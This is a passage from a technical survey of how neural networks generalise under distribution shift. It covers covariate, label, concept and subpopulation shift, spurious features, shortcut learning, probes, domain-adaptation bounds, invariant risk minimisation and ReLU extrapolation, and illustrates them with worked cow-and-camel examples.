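# Robustness of learned knowledge in neural networks under distribution shift

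## Distribution shift, spurious features and learned representations

A neural network is a program whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm feeds the network examples, compares its outputs with the correct answers and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. For an image classifier, each example is a pair $(x, y)$ of a picture $x$ and a label $y$, such as "cow". The training examples come from a population called the training distribution, $P_{tr}(x,y)$. Developers usually test the trained network on pictures they set aside at random from the same collection.

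Those pictures also come from the training distribution (they are in-distribution, or ID), so a high score on them does not guarantee a high score on pictures from another camera, country or season. A distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the data on which people test or use the network. Data from a different distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD), and a network that stays accurate on them shows OOD generalisation. Many networks lose accuracy on OOD data. This can happen because the network never acquired the relevant knowledge in a form that survives the change, or because the information is still in the network but is no longer used to produce the answer, and these two problems need different repairs.

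### Kinds of shift

The joint distribution of pictures and labels factorises in two ways, $P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y|x) = P(y)\,P(x|y)$, and the standard names for shifts depend on which factor changes between training and test.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of images changes ($P_{tr}(x) \neq P_{te}(x)$) but the relation between image and label stays fixed ($P_{tr}(y|x) = P_{te}(y|x)$). The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to sort cartoons, where a cat is still labelled a cat. Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz (2024) write in *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* that a common cause in hospitals is a different scanner or imaging protocol. They add that a network can still fail when $P(y|x)$ is fixed, because with finite data, training may favour a simple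 function that works where training images were plentiful and fails where they were rare.

In label shift, the reverse case, the mix of labels changes, $P_{tr}(y) \neq P_{te}(y)$, but each class looks as it did before, so $P(x|y)$ is constant. In an epidemic, for example, more chest X-rays show sick lungs, but a sick lung looks the same. Suppose a network flags 90% of sick lungs and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. If one patient in a hundred is sick, about 8% of the patients it flags have the disease. If one in ten is sick, half of the patients flagged by the same network do.

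In concept shift, the distribution of inputs stays the same, $P_{tr}(x) = P_{te}(x)$, but the correct labels for those inputs change, $P_{tr}(y|x) \neq P_{te}(y|x)$. Dombrowski and colleagues give the example of a patchy pattern in chest X-rays that radiologists might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that no network can prepare for arbitrary changes of this kind, because they originate outside anything the learning procedure has access to. Concept shift is therefore a poor test of whether knowledge is robust, since the knowledge has gone out of date.

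In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe subpopulation shift as a change in the weights of groups within the data, from $P_{tr} = \sum_g \alpha_g P_g$ in training to $P_{te} = \sum_g \beta_g P_g$ in testing. In Waterbirds, a widely used set of bird pictures, the groups are the four combinations of bird type (water or land) and background (water or land). The largest group supplies 3,498 of the 4,795 training pictures and the smallest only 56, so a network can do badly on the smallest group with little effect on its average accuracy. Groups can also be absent from training ($\alpha_g = 0$), and *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) counts hidden sub-classes as groups too.

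Covariate, label and concept shift overlap in practice. Dombrowski and colleagues use the arrival of a pandemic as an example of each, and a real pandemic would bring all three at once.

Research on adversarial attacks and on OOD detection shares some of this vocabulary. An adversarial attack deliberately searches for a small change to an input that makes a particular network err, so it tests the worst case, whereas work on OOD generalisation mostly concerns changes that arise without an adversary. OOD detection means recognising inputs that the network can't handle and withholding an answer, usually by rejecting inputs whose score falls below a threshold. Training that improves detection can worsen generalisation. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) describes a standard image network trained to be uncertain away from its training data, which became better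 at detecting unfamiliar classes but worse at classifying shifted images of familiar ones. Researchers also disagree about where to draw the line between the two tasks. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) associates covariate shift mainly with generalisation and new classes with detection. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) objects that some covariate shifts degrade an image so badly that the network should reject it.

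### Cows, camels and the background

A core feature is a property of the input whose relation to the label holds across all the distributions of interest. A spurious feature predicts the label in training, but its relation to the label changes or vanishes elsewhere. The usual illustration is a thought experiment about cows and camels from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), which is easier to follow with some invented numbers.

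A dataset might contain 500 photos of cows and 500 of camels, with 95% of the cows on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. The four groups are then 475 cows on grass, 25 cows on sand, 475 camels on sand and 25 camels on grass. One rule uses only the background and predicts "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand. Another uses only the animal's shape and is right 90% of the time in every group.

| Test photos | Cows on grass, camels on sand | Background rule | Shape rule |
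|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| Balanced backgrounds | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Reversed backgrounds | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| Worst group only | 0% | 0% | 90% |

On the training photos, the background rule makes 50 mistakes and the shape rule makes 100, so a procedure that minimises training error selects the background rule. That rule would also do better on a random held-back sample of the same photos. But its accuracy equals the share of animals in their usual place, so the shape rule is more accurate when that share is below 90%.

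The last row gives worst-group accuracy, the network's lowest accuracy on any group, where a group is a combination of label and spurious feature. Accuracy on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the accuracies on each, so it cannot fall below the lowest one. A network with high worst-group accuracy will therefore stay accurate however the groups are reweighted, but not necessarily if a new group appears or the examples in an existing group look different.

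Yang and colleagues express the effect of the background with Bayes' theorem. They treat a picture as core features $x_{core}$ plus an attribute $a$, here the background:

$$P(y|x) = \frac{P(x_{core}|y)}{P(x_{core})} \cdot \frac{P(a|y,x_{core})}{P(a|x_{core})} \cdot P(y)$$

A spurious correlation enters through the middle factor. If we ignore shape for simplicity, grass is 0.95/0.50 = 1.9 times as common among cows as in the photos overall, and 0.05/0.50 = 0.1 times as common among camels, so seeing grass multiplies the odds of "cow" by 1.9/0.1 = 19. In the balanced photos, both ratios are 1 and the background gives no information about the animal. A shape reading that is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds by only 9. If its mistakes are unrelated to the background, even a classifier that weighs both clues correctly for the training data will call a cow-shaped animal on sand a camel,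 at odds of 19 to 9.

The reversal of backgrounds also shows that the name of a shift can depend on which features are considered. It is a subpopulation shift, since only the group proportions change. Given the whole image, it is also a covariate shift, because a cow on sand is labeled a cow both before and after the reversal. For a classifier that uses only the background, it amounts to concept shift, because the relation between background and label has flipped.

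In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) report a counterpart to the thought experiment in real photographs. They gave pictures of cows to a commercial tagging service, which returned "cow" with 0.99 confidence for a cow on a pasture. For one beach scene, its top five labels contained no animal, and for another the only animal label was "mammal". They also trained a classifier on wildlife-camera pictures from the American Southwest. Its error was 19.06% at the camera locations it had trained on and 41.04% at new ones, although the species and region were the same. Cropping the pictures to the animal reduced the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%, so the error rate was still more than twice as high at new locations. Because cropping removed most of the scenery, something else must have contributed to this gap.

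Spurious features also occur in text. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a thesis on shift in language data, describes how crowd workers who were asked to write a sentence contradicting a given one often used "not" and "never". As a result, negation predicted the label "contradiction", and models trained on those sentences performed badly on examples without that pattern.

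Whether a feature counts as spurious is partly a decision. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past, so their definition depends on a forecast. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a spurious attribute as one that does not predict the label. This must refer to the world at large, because the attribute predicts the label well in the training data. Some medical cases are hard to classify. Melanoma is more common in people with lighter skin, and Dombrowski and colleagues note that removing such information from a model can make its diagnoses worse. Whether skin tone is a core feature depends on the populations in which doctors will use the model.

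### Shortcut learning

Relying on a spurious feature is known as taking a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) popularized the term and argued that many separately reported failures of neural networks were one phenomenon. Researchers had previously described it as dataset bias, learning under covariate shift and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around it.

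Their definition narrows down the set of possible decision rules. Only some of the rules a network could implement fit the training data. Only some of these also work on fresh ID data; the rest have overfitted. Of the rules that pass both tests, those that fail on OOD data are shortcuts, and what remains is the intended solution.

In a toy experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left of the picture and the moons in the other two corners. The network could have separated the two classes by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. It used position, which caused no errors on the training data, and its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes appeared elsewhere. A convolutional network could not have taken that shortcut, because its design makes it largely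 indifferent to position. The preference for one feature over another therefore depends on the network and the training procedure as well as on the data.

Geirhos and colleagues also observe that networks can generalise very far in unintended directions, for instance labelling an abstract pattern "guitar" with high certainty. They describe the typical failure as "a failure to generalise in the intended direction". This claim about behaviour leaves open what the network has encoded about the features it does not use in its predictions.

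### Reading information from inside a network

The layers of a network before the last one turn an input $x$ into a vector of internal activations $\Phi(x)$, called the representation. The last layer, called the classifier head $w$, turns the representation into a prediction $w(\Phi(x))$.

The cow and camel photos show how a network can fail after a shift even though its representation still contains the feature it needs. Suppose the representation of a photo consists of two numbers: $b$, which is +1 for grass and −1 for sand, and $s$, which is +1 for a cow-like shape and −1 for a camel-like one. The best head for the training photos computes $2.9b + 2.2s$ (the weights are the logarithms of the odds 19 and 9) and answers "cow" when the sum is positive. For a cow-shaped animal on sand the sum is −0.7, so the answer is "camel". Because $b$ has the larger weight, the background always determines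 the answer, and the network gets every cow on sand wrong. But $s$ is still in the representation and is as accurate as before, so a new head with weight 0 on $b$ would be right 90% of the time.

Researchers look for such unused information with a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's representations while the network itself stays unchanged. They often report the result as an AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. For example, if three cows (the positive examples) score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two camels score 0.5 and 0.2, the cow scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not change if a shift raises every score by the same amount, though a fixed cut-off may then misclassify half the photos.

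Knowledge can therefore be robust in two senses. The network may still answer correctly after the shift, or a probe may still recover the information from the representation, regardless of the network's answer. The network with the $2.9b + 2.2s$ head fails completely on cows that stand on sand, so its knowledge of shape is robust only in the second sense.

A similar gap between a network's representation and its outputs has been measured in out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a network on Waterbirds and set the detection threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. Using a score computed from the network's outputs, the detector also accepted 47.53% of unrelated images, compared with 0.80% using a score computed from the representation. But for scenes of land or water with no bird,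 which shared the spurious background, using the representation reduced the share accepted only from 74.68% to 69.35%.

A probe fitted on the original cow and camel photos would pick up the background just as the head did, so the choice of data for the probe matters. A probe that works when fitted on shifted data shows that the information is present. One that was fitted before the shift and still works afterwards also shows that the network encodes the information in the same way. Neither result shows that the network uses it. Dombrowski and colleagues recount an experiment in which Glocker and co-workers froze a network trained to detect disease in chest X-rays and fitted a new last layer that could predict the patient's race from its features. Features from a network trained on everyday photographs worked equally well. The result could not settle whether race played any part in the diagnosis.

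Several kinds of evidence bear on the two senses, and they differ in what they can establish:

- Theory can prove what a learner will or will not achieve outside its training data, given assumptions that real data may not meet.
- Laboratory experiments with planted cues can show cause and effect, since the experimenter knows which feature is spurious and controls its strength. The cues are often artificial.
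- Benchmarks of naturally shifted images measure what real changes cost in accuracy. They also reveal effective robustness, meaning OOD accuracy beyond what a model's ID accuracy would predict from the trend of other models, but they rarely isolate a cause.
- Internal measurements, with probes or retrained heads, can locate a failure in the representation or in the classifier on top of it.
- Field studies in hospitals and on roads record what happens in use, where several shifts arrive together.
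- Tests that withhold a whole regime, such as a range of weather or a family of molecules, check whether a network can go beyond the cases it has seen.
- Studies of language models have to cope with training text so broad that its limits are hard to find. Some use perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a model finds a text, as a stand-in for distance from training.
- Trials of remedies put explanations to the test: if a method removes the supposed cause and accuracy under shift does not recover, the explanation was at best incomplete.

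## What theory can guarantee outside the training data

When test data come from the training distribution, learning theory guarantees that a model trained on enough examples for its complexity will have an error rate on new data close to its training error rate. This guarantee does not extend to out-of-distribution data, so theorists have looked for assumptions about the training and test distributions, or about the network, under which a weaker guarantee holds.

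### A bound on the error after a shift

In *A theory of learning from different domains* (2009), Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues bound the error of a classifier on a target distribution $T$ when its labelled training data come from a source distribution $S$. Training selects a rule $h$ from a set $H$ of available rules. For a neural network, $H$ contains every function that the network could compute with some setting of its weights. Every rule in $H$ satisfies

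$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{H\Delta H}(S,T) + \lambda$$

Here $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ are the rule's error rates on the source and the target. The middle term contains the HΔH-divergence, which measures how much the disagreements between available rules change with the shift:

$$d_{H\Delta H}(S,T) = 2 \sup_{h,h' \in H} \big| P_S[h(x) \neq h'(x)] - P_T[h(x) \neq h'(x)] \big|$$

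The divergence compares how often two rules disagree on source inputs with how often they disagree on target inputs. It is twice the largest gap between these two rates over all pairs of rules. The calculation uses no labels, so developers can estimate the divergence from unlabelled target photos. The last term, $\lambda = \min_{h \in H} [\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_T(h)]$, is the smallest sum of source and target errors that any single available rule achieves.

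The proof compares $h$ with the rule $h^*$ that achieves $\lambda$. On the target, $h$ can err only where $h^*$ errs or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the target exceeds their rate on the source by at most half the divergence. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one errs, which happens at a rate of at most $\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_S(h^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

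In the cow and camel photos, 95% of the animals stand on their usual background in the source data, and 5% do after the reversal. Suppose that $H$ contains only rules whose sole input is the background: "grass means cow", "grass means camel", "always cow" and "always camel". "Grass means cow" has an error of 0.05 before the reversal and 0.95 after it, "grass means camel" has errors of 0.95 and 0.05, and the constant rules have an error of 0.5 in both sets. Each rule's two errors sum to 1, so $\lambda = 1$. If $H$ also includes the shape rule, which errs 10% of the time in both sets, $\lambda$ falls to 0.2.

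Adding the shape rule also raises the divergence. Half of the source photos and half of the target photos show grass, so any two background rules disagree equally often in both sets, and the divergence for background rules alone is 0. The background and shape rules disagree on 14% of the source photos and 86% of the target photos, so with the shape rule included, half the divergence is 0.72.

| Available rules | Rule in use | Source error | Half the divergence | λ | Bound on target error | Actual target error |
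|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | Background | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Background and shape | Background | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Background and shape | Shape | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.2 | 1.02 | 0.10 |

The bound is nearly exact for the background rule but useless for the shape rule, since no error rate can exceed 1 anyway. Because the same divergence and $\lambda$ apply to every rule in $H$, one pair of rules that agree on the training distribution but disagree after the shift worsens the guarantee for all of them. A large bound is therefore weak evidence that a particular network will fail. A big network can probably represent some rule that works on both distributions, so its $\lambda$ may well be small, but that doesn't mean training will select that rule.

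Estimating the divergence from finite samples adds a further term, $4\sqrt{(2d\log(2m') + \log(2/\delta))/m'}$. Here $m'$ is the number of unlabelled inputs from each distribution, $1-\delta$ is the confidence level, and $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the rules in $H$ can label in every possible way. With a million photos from each distribution and 95% confidence, this term is about 0.07 for $d = 10$ but more than 2 for $d = 10{,}000$. Large networks have an even larger $d$, so the formula is too loose to give a useful bound for them, though it still separates the ways a shift can increase error.

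### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Computing $\lambda$ requires labels from the target distribution. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved that an algorithm in general needs both a small divergence and a small $\lambda$, even if it trains on unlabelled target photos as well as labelled source photos. Together these two conditions are enough for learning to succeed, but if we replace either of them with the assumption of covariate shift, every algorithm fails on some problems.

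Their construction uses points on a line. The source could be the odd numbers from 1 to 999, all labelled 0, and the target could be the even numbers from 2 to 1,000. The available rules are thresholds, which predict 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. Two thresholds disagree only between their cut-offs, and any such interval contains almost the same share of the odd numbers as of the even ones, so the divergence between source and target is tiny. The covariate shift assumption also holds, because no number is in both sets and so none can have a different label in each.

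But the even numbers might all have label 0 or all have label 1, and the learner's data would be the same in both cases. A classifier that is wrong on 30% of the even numbers under one labelling is wrong on 70% under the other. So for any algorithm, and any amount of data of this kind, there is a labelling for which the error is at least one half with probability at least one half.

The example is artificial, but it exposes a weakness in the usual way of reasoning about covariate shift. When the possible inputs far outnumber the samples, as with photographs, the same input will rarely occur in both training and test data. The assumption that the relationship between inputs and labels stays fixed then rules out almost nothing. A learner that has never seen a particular photo of a cow on sand can't deduce its label from that assumption alone.

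A common response to covariate shift is to re-weight the training examples so that those resembling the target data count for more. Ben-David and colleagues give two cases in which this has opposite effects. In both, the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have label 1, except for those between 0.7 and 0.9, which have label 0. All target inputs lie above 0.9. The best threshold for the training data predicts 1 below 0.7 and 0 above, so it predicts 0 for every target input. Re-weighting changes those predictions to 1, which makes them all right if the target labels are 1 and all wrong if they are 0. $\lambda$ is small in both cases (0.2 and 0.1), and the learner cannot tell which case it is in. The second case is not yet covariate shift, because some inputs have different labels in the training and target data, but interleaving the training and target points as before removes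 the overlap and completes the proof.

Ben-David and Urner found in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions about how the source and target relate, the number of examples a learner needs can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. They also describe settings where unlabelled data provably help, because most of the examples needed can be unlabelled target data.

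These are all worst-case results. For every algorithm there is some labelling on which it fails, but the labels of real animals or tumours need not be like that.

### Learning from several environments

One source of extra information is training data that come from several known environments, such as different countries or hospitals. A relation that varies between them is a poor candidate for one that will hold elsewhere. Arjovsky and colleagues turned this idea into a training objective, invariant risk minimisation (IRM). It looks for a representation $\Phi$ on which one classifier head $w$ is optimal in every training environment $e$ at once:

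$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for all } e$$

where $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. Suppose that 80% of the animals stand on their usual background in one country and 90% in another. A head that uses only the background should multiply the odds of "cow" by 4 on seeing grass in the first country and by 9 in the second, so no single head is optimal in both. A cow-like shape multiplies the odds by 9 in both. The constraint therefore excludes a representation of the background alone and permits one of the shape alone. Ordinary training on the pooled photos has no such constraint and would use both.

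The constraint is hard to enforce exactly, since checking each candidate representation means solving another optimisation problem. Arjovsky and colleagues instead fix the head at the number 1 and add a penalty, $\rho\,\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\|^2$, for each environment. The penalty is zero when scaling the network's output slightly up or down would not reduce the loss in that environment. The constant $\rho$ sets the weight given to invariance relative to accuracy.

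"Invariant Risk Minimization" connects invariance with causation through a small regression problem. A variable $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$. The noise in $X_1$ and in $Y$ has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in another, while $X_2$ is $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. Because $X_2$ tracks $Y$ closely, the best predictor that uses both variables relies mostly on the effect, $X_2$. It gives $X_2$ a weight of 0.91 and $X_1$ a weight of 0.09 in the first environment, and 0.95 and 0.05 in the second. If someone then sets $X_2$ to a million, the prediction is off by roughly 900,000. The rule that predicts $Y$ from $X_1$ alone has a weight of 1 in both environments and is unaffected by the change to $X_2$.

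For linear problems, Arjovsky and colleagues proved that invariance across the training environments extends to all environments if the training environments are diverse and numerous enough. With $d$ input dimensions and a representation of rank $r$, the required number is about $d - r + d/r$, or 100 for $d = 100$ and $r = 10$. Two were often enough in their experiments, but they could not prove a similar result for non-linear representations.

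*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) derives exactly how many training environments IRM needs to ignore spurious features in a simple model. Each example has a label $y = \pm 1$, core features whose average is $y\mu_c$ in every environment, and $d_e$ spurious features whose average $y\mu_e$ depends on the environment. All features have Gaussian noise, and the learner has unlimited data from each of $E$ environments. When the input is a linear function of the features, the best solution to the IRM objective ignores the spurious features if $E > d_e$ and relies on them otherwise, apart from some degenerate cases.

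IRM can accept a combination of spurious features as invariant when there are too few training environments. Suppose that in country A, cows score 3 on average for the greenness of the scene and 1 for its brightness, and camels score −3 and −1. In country B, the averages are 1 and 3 for cows, and −1 and −3 for camels. Each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The usefulness of each score differs between the countries, but their sum averages 4 for cows and −4 for camels in both, so it passes the IRM test. A rule based on the sum is right 99.8% of the time in these countries, so it looks better than a shape rule that is right 90% of the time. In a country where the averages for cows and camels are swapped, the sum rule is right only 0.2% of the time. A third training country where cows average 2 and 5 would expose the problem, because no weighted combination of the two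 scores has the same average in all three.

Real images could have thousands of spurious dimensions, but few datasets have thousands of environments. The non-linear case is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a classifier that behaves like the ideal invariant one close to the training environments and like an ordinarily trained one everywhere else. With 1,000 spurious dimensions, it can depart from the ideal on fewer than one in $10^{54}$ training examples, so no realistic dataset would reveal the difference. Yet it misclassifies almost every example in a sufficiently distant environment where the spurious correlations reverse. If the test environment is close to the training ones, ordinary training would already do reasonably well. The same argument applies to several later variants of IRM.

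This proof shows that the objective does not rule out a bad solution, but not whether gradient descent, the usual training procedure, would find it.

### What robust behaviour implies about knowledge

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask what a system must have learned if it performs well under many shifts. They describe the environment as a causal Bayesian network, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, with a probability distribution for each variable given its direct causes. An agent observes some of the variables, makes a decision and receives a utility. Classification is a special case in which the decision is a label and the utility depends on whether the label is correct.

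The shifts are local interventions, which change a variable by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as setting it to a constant or moving an object by a set distance. Random mixtures of these interventions also count. The agent's regret $\delta$ is how far its expected utility after a shift falls below the best achievable after that shift.

Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent is optimal under every such mixture, its decisions determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that directly or indirectly influences the utility. If its regret is small but not zero, its decisions determine an approximate model whose errors grow in proportion to $\delta$, and weak causal links may be missing. They also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

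The proof recovers probabilities from the points where the best decision changes. Suppose that 20% of patients have a disease, and an agent must guess whether a patient is sick without any other information. An intervention then infects each patient with probability $q$. The share of sick patients becomes $q + (1-q) \times 0.2$, which passes one half at $q = 0.375$, so an optimal agent that knows $q$ switches its guess from "healthy" to "sick" at that point. An observer who sees the switch can solve $q + (1-q)p = 0.5$ for the original share $p$ and recover the 20%. Similar experiments on the causes of the disease show how those causes affect it. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes the intuition as an induction in which the agent must know how the direct causes of the utility affect it, then how their causes affect them, and so on.

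The theorem requires strong assumptions. The agent must have low regret under interventions on all the environment's variables, including hidden ones. The best decision must depend on the distribution, since otherwise the agent would have no need to adapt. The agent's decision must not affect the environment, so the theorem applies to classifiers but not to most robots. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a corresponding result for agents whose actions do change their environment. Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent knows which shift has occurred. This makes the task easier, so an agent that doesn't know the shift would need at least the same knowledge.

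Low regret is a stricter standard than stable accuracy. The shape rule is 90% accurate whatever the background, so by most definitions it is robust to changes of background. But if every cow stood on grass and every camel on sand, an agent that knew this could use the background to be right every time, and the shape rule's regret would be 0.1. The rule ignores the background and contains no model of how animals and backgrounds are related. A network can therefore pass many tests of OOD generalisation without meeting the theorem's conditions.

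The theorem also does not show that training will produce a causal model. If the data don't identify the causal structure, rewarding good performance cannot identify it either. A learner with unlimited labelled examples from a single distribution can work out how often each image goes with each label, but in general it cannot tell from this whether the label causes the features or the features cause the label. Unlabelled data from shifted distributions can, in principle, help determine the causal direction.

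The theorem implies that the agent's policy is "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that someone who could query its decisions under all the shifts could reconstruct the model. Richens and Everitt demonstrated such a reconstruction on simulated environments with two hidden binary variables. The equivalence does not imply that a probe would find the causal graph in the network's representation, or that the network uses such a graph to compute its answers.

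### Straight lines outside the training range

The results so far apply to learners in general. Others depend on the kind of network. Many networks use ReLU units, which compute $\max(0,z)$: they pass positive inputs through unchanged and output zero for negative ones. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear. The following small network fits the curve $y = x^2$ between 0 and 3:

$$f(x) = \max(0,x) + 2\max(0,x-1) + 2\max(0,x-2)$$

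It is exact at 0, 1, 2 and 3 and off by at most 0.25 in between. But above 2 all three units are active, so the slope stays fixed and $f(x) = 5x - 6$.

| $x$ | True value $x^2$ | Network output |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 16 | 14 |
| 10 | 100 | 44 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 494 |
| −3 | 9 | 0 |

Any ReLU network must eventually become linear in this way, since it has finitely many units. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, show that trained networks do so soon after the inputs leave the range of the training data. They prove that along any direction from the origin, the slope of a two-layer network approaches a constant, with an error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the distance. The proof covers the "neural tangent kernel" regime, an idealisation in which the network is infinitely wide and learns in infinitely small steps. In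 their experiments, networks of various depths and widths showed the same pattern. Outside the training range, a straight line fitted the predictions along each direction with an $R^2$ above 0.99.

These networks can therefore extrapolate only functions that are close to linear along such directions, and whether they do depends on the training data. A network trained on $y = 2x$ only for positive $x$ could learn $2\max(0,x)$, which fits the training data perfectly but gives 0 instead of −6 at $x = -3$. Xu and colleagues prove that the idealised two-layer network recovers a linear function everywhere, given enough data, if the training distribution covers every direction from the origin.

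They suggest that this helps explain why spurious correlations do harm, because if camels appear only in deserts, some combinations of features are missing from training. The explanation fits that extreme case better than the earlier example, where 25 camels stood on grass and every combination was present.

The limits also depend on what designers build into the network. In the example above, a network that receives $x^2$ as an input only has to learn a linear function. Xu and colleagues found that two-layer networks with quadratic units extrapolated quadratic functions well, while four-layer ones did not, because the extra layers produce higher powers. They also found that graph neural networks, which process data made of nodes and connections, could solve shortest-path problems on graphs unlike those in training when the right non-linear steps were built in. To make these choices, designers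 need to know something about the form of the answer in advance.

Linear extrapolation matters most directly for models whose numerical inputs can go beyond the training range, such as a temperature higher than any on record. It applies less directly to image models, because pixel values have fixed limits and a photo of a cow on a beach isn't necessarily farther from the origin than one of a cow in a field.

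## Why training picks up spurious features

In the cow and camel photos, the shape rule was right only 90% of the time, so a learner could improve its accuracy on in-distribution photos by also using the background. But networks use spurious features even in easier tasks, where a core feature alone predicts the label perfectly.

To find out why, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied deliberately simple tasks in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*. The core features determine the label and have the same distribution everywhere. The spurious feature takes only two values in training and is independent of the core features once the label is known. A linear classifier computes the score $w_c \cdot x_c + w_s x_s$ from the core features $x_c$ and the spurious feature $x_s$, and predicts the label, +1 or −1, from the score's sign. Two properties of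 the training data, which they call geometric skew and statistical skew, still lead to a non-zero $w_s$. They proved that linear classifiers do not rely on the spurious feature in these tasks when both skews are absent.

### Geometric skew

A classifier's margin on an example is its score multiplied by the label, so it is positive when the prediction is right. Among classifiers that give every training example a margin of at least 1, the maximum-margin classifier has the smallest weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). If a linear rule can separate the classes, gradient descent on the usual classification losses approaches this classifier, up to an overall scale, as training continues indefinitely.

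Suppose $x_c$ measures an animal's shape and is positive for cows and negative for camels, while $x_s$ is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. Most animals stand on their usual background. This majority is large enough to include some oddly shaped animals, for which $x_c$ is only ±0.5. The few animals on the wrong background all have clear shapes, with $|x_c| \geq 2$.

| Classifier | $w_c$ | $w_s$ | Norm | Lowest majority margin | Lowest minority margin |
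|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Maximum margin | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A classifier that ignores the background needs a large core weight to give the oddly shaped animals a margin of 1. Using the background as well achieves the same margin with a smaller core weight and half the total norm. Both classifiers label every training photo correctly, but the maximum-margin classifier, which uses the background, gives an oddly shaped cow on sand a score of $0.8 \times 0.5 - 0.6 = -0.2$ and so labels it a camel.

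Geometric skew is the gap between the norm needed to fit the minority using only core features, $\|w_{min}\|$ (0.5 here), and the norm needed to fit all the data using only those features, $\|w_{all}\|$ (2 here). For a spurious feature of size 1, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the spurious weight $w_s$ is at most $\|w_{all}\|/\|w_{min}\| - 1$ when the minority is the easier group to fit. A positive spurious weight lowers the minority's margins, so the core weights must give that group a margin of $1 + w_s$, which requires a norm of at least $(1+w_s)\|w_{min}\|$. This norm cannot exceed $\|w_{all}\|$, because a core-only classifier with norm $\|w_{all}\|$ already fits all the data. They also prove a lower bound, which approaches 1 when fitting all the data takes a large norm and fitting the minority takes a far smaller one. With a spurious weight of 1, reversing the feature lowers a margin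 by 2, enough to turn a margin of 1 into an error.

The theorem assumes the skew, and the evidence that real data have it is experimental. On handwritten digits and small photographs, the required norm grew with the number of examples. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect that larger samples contain rarer and harder cases, but they do not prove it. They also sampled 591 training examples from a tabular dataset on obesity so that the use of public transport matched the obesity label in all but 10. The maximum-margin classifier was right for 99.5% of the test examples where the two matched and 57.2% of those where they did not. When they trained it on the original data, where the two were almost unrelated, it made no test errors.

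For neural networks the geometric argument is only informal, but it can explain some failures whose cause is hard to see in the images. In one experiment, nearly all the training pictures of cats and dogs were bluish and about one in a thousand was greenish, regardless of species, so colour alone could not predict the label. Accuracy still fell by at least 20 percentage points when every test picture was greenish. Subtracting the green channel from the blue one gives a copy of the picture when it is bluish and a negative of it when it is greenish. A rule based on this difference therefore works for almost all the training pictures and fails on the test pictures.

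### Statistical skew

The second mechanism operates even when the maximum-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature. Let the core feature equal the label, $x_c = y = \pm 1$, and let the spurious feature be $2y$ with probability $p = 0.95$ and $-2y$ otherwise. A core weight of 1 gives every example a margin of 1, and any nonzero spurious weight would lower the margin of one group.

Write $m = 2w_s$ for the spurious contribution to the score. The margin is then $w_c + m$ for majority examples and $w_c - m$ for minority ones. The exponential loss, $e^{-\text{margin}}$, has the average

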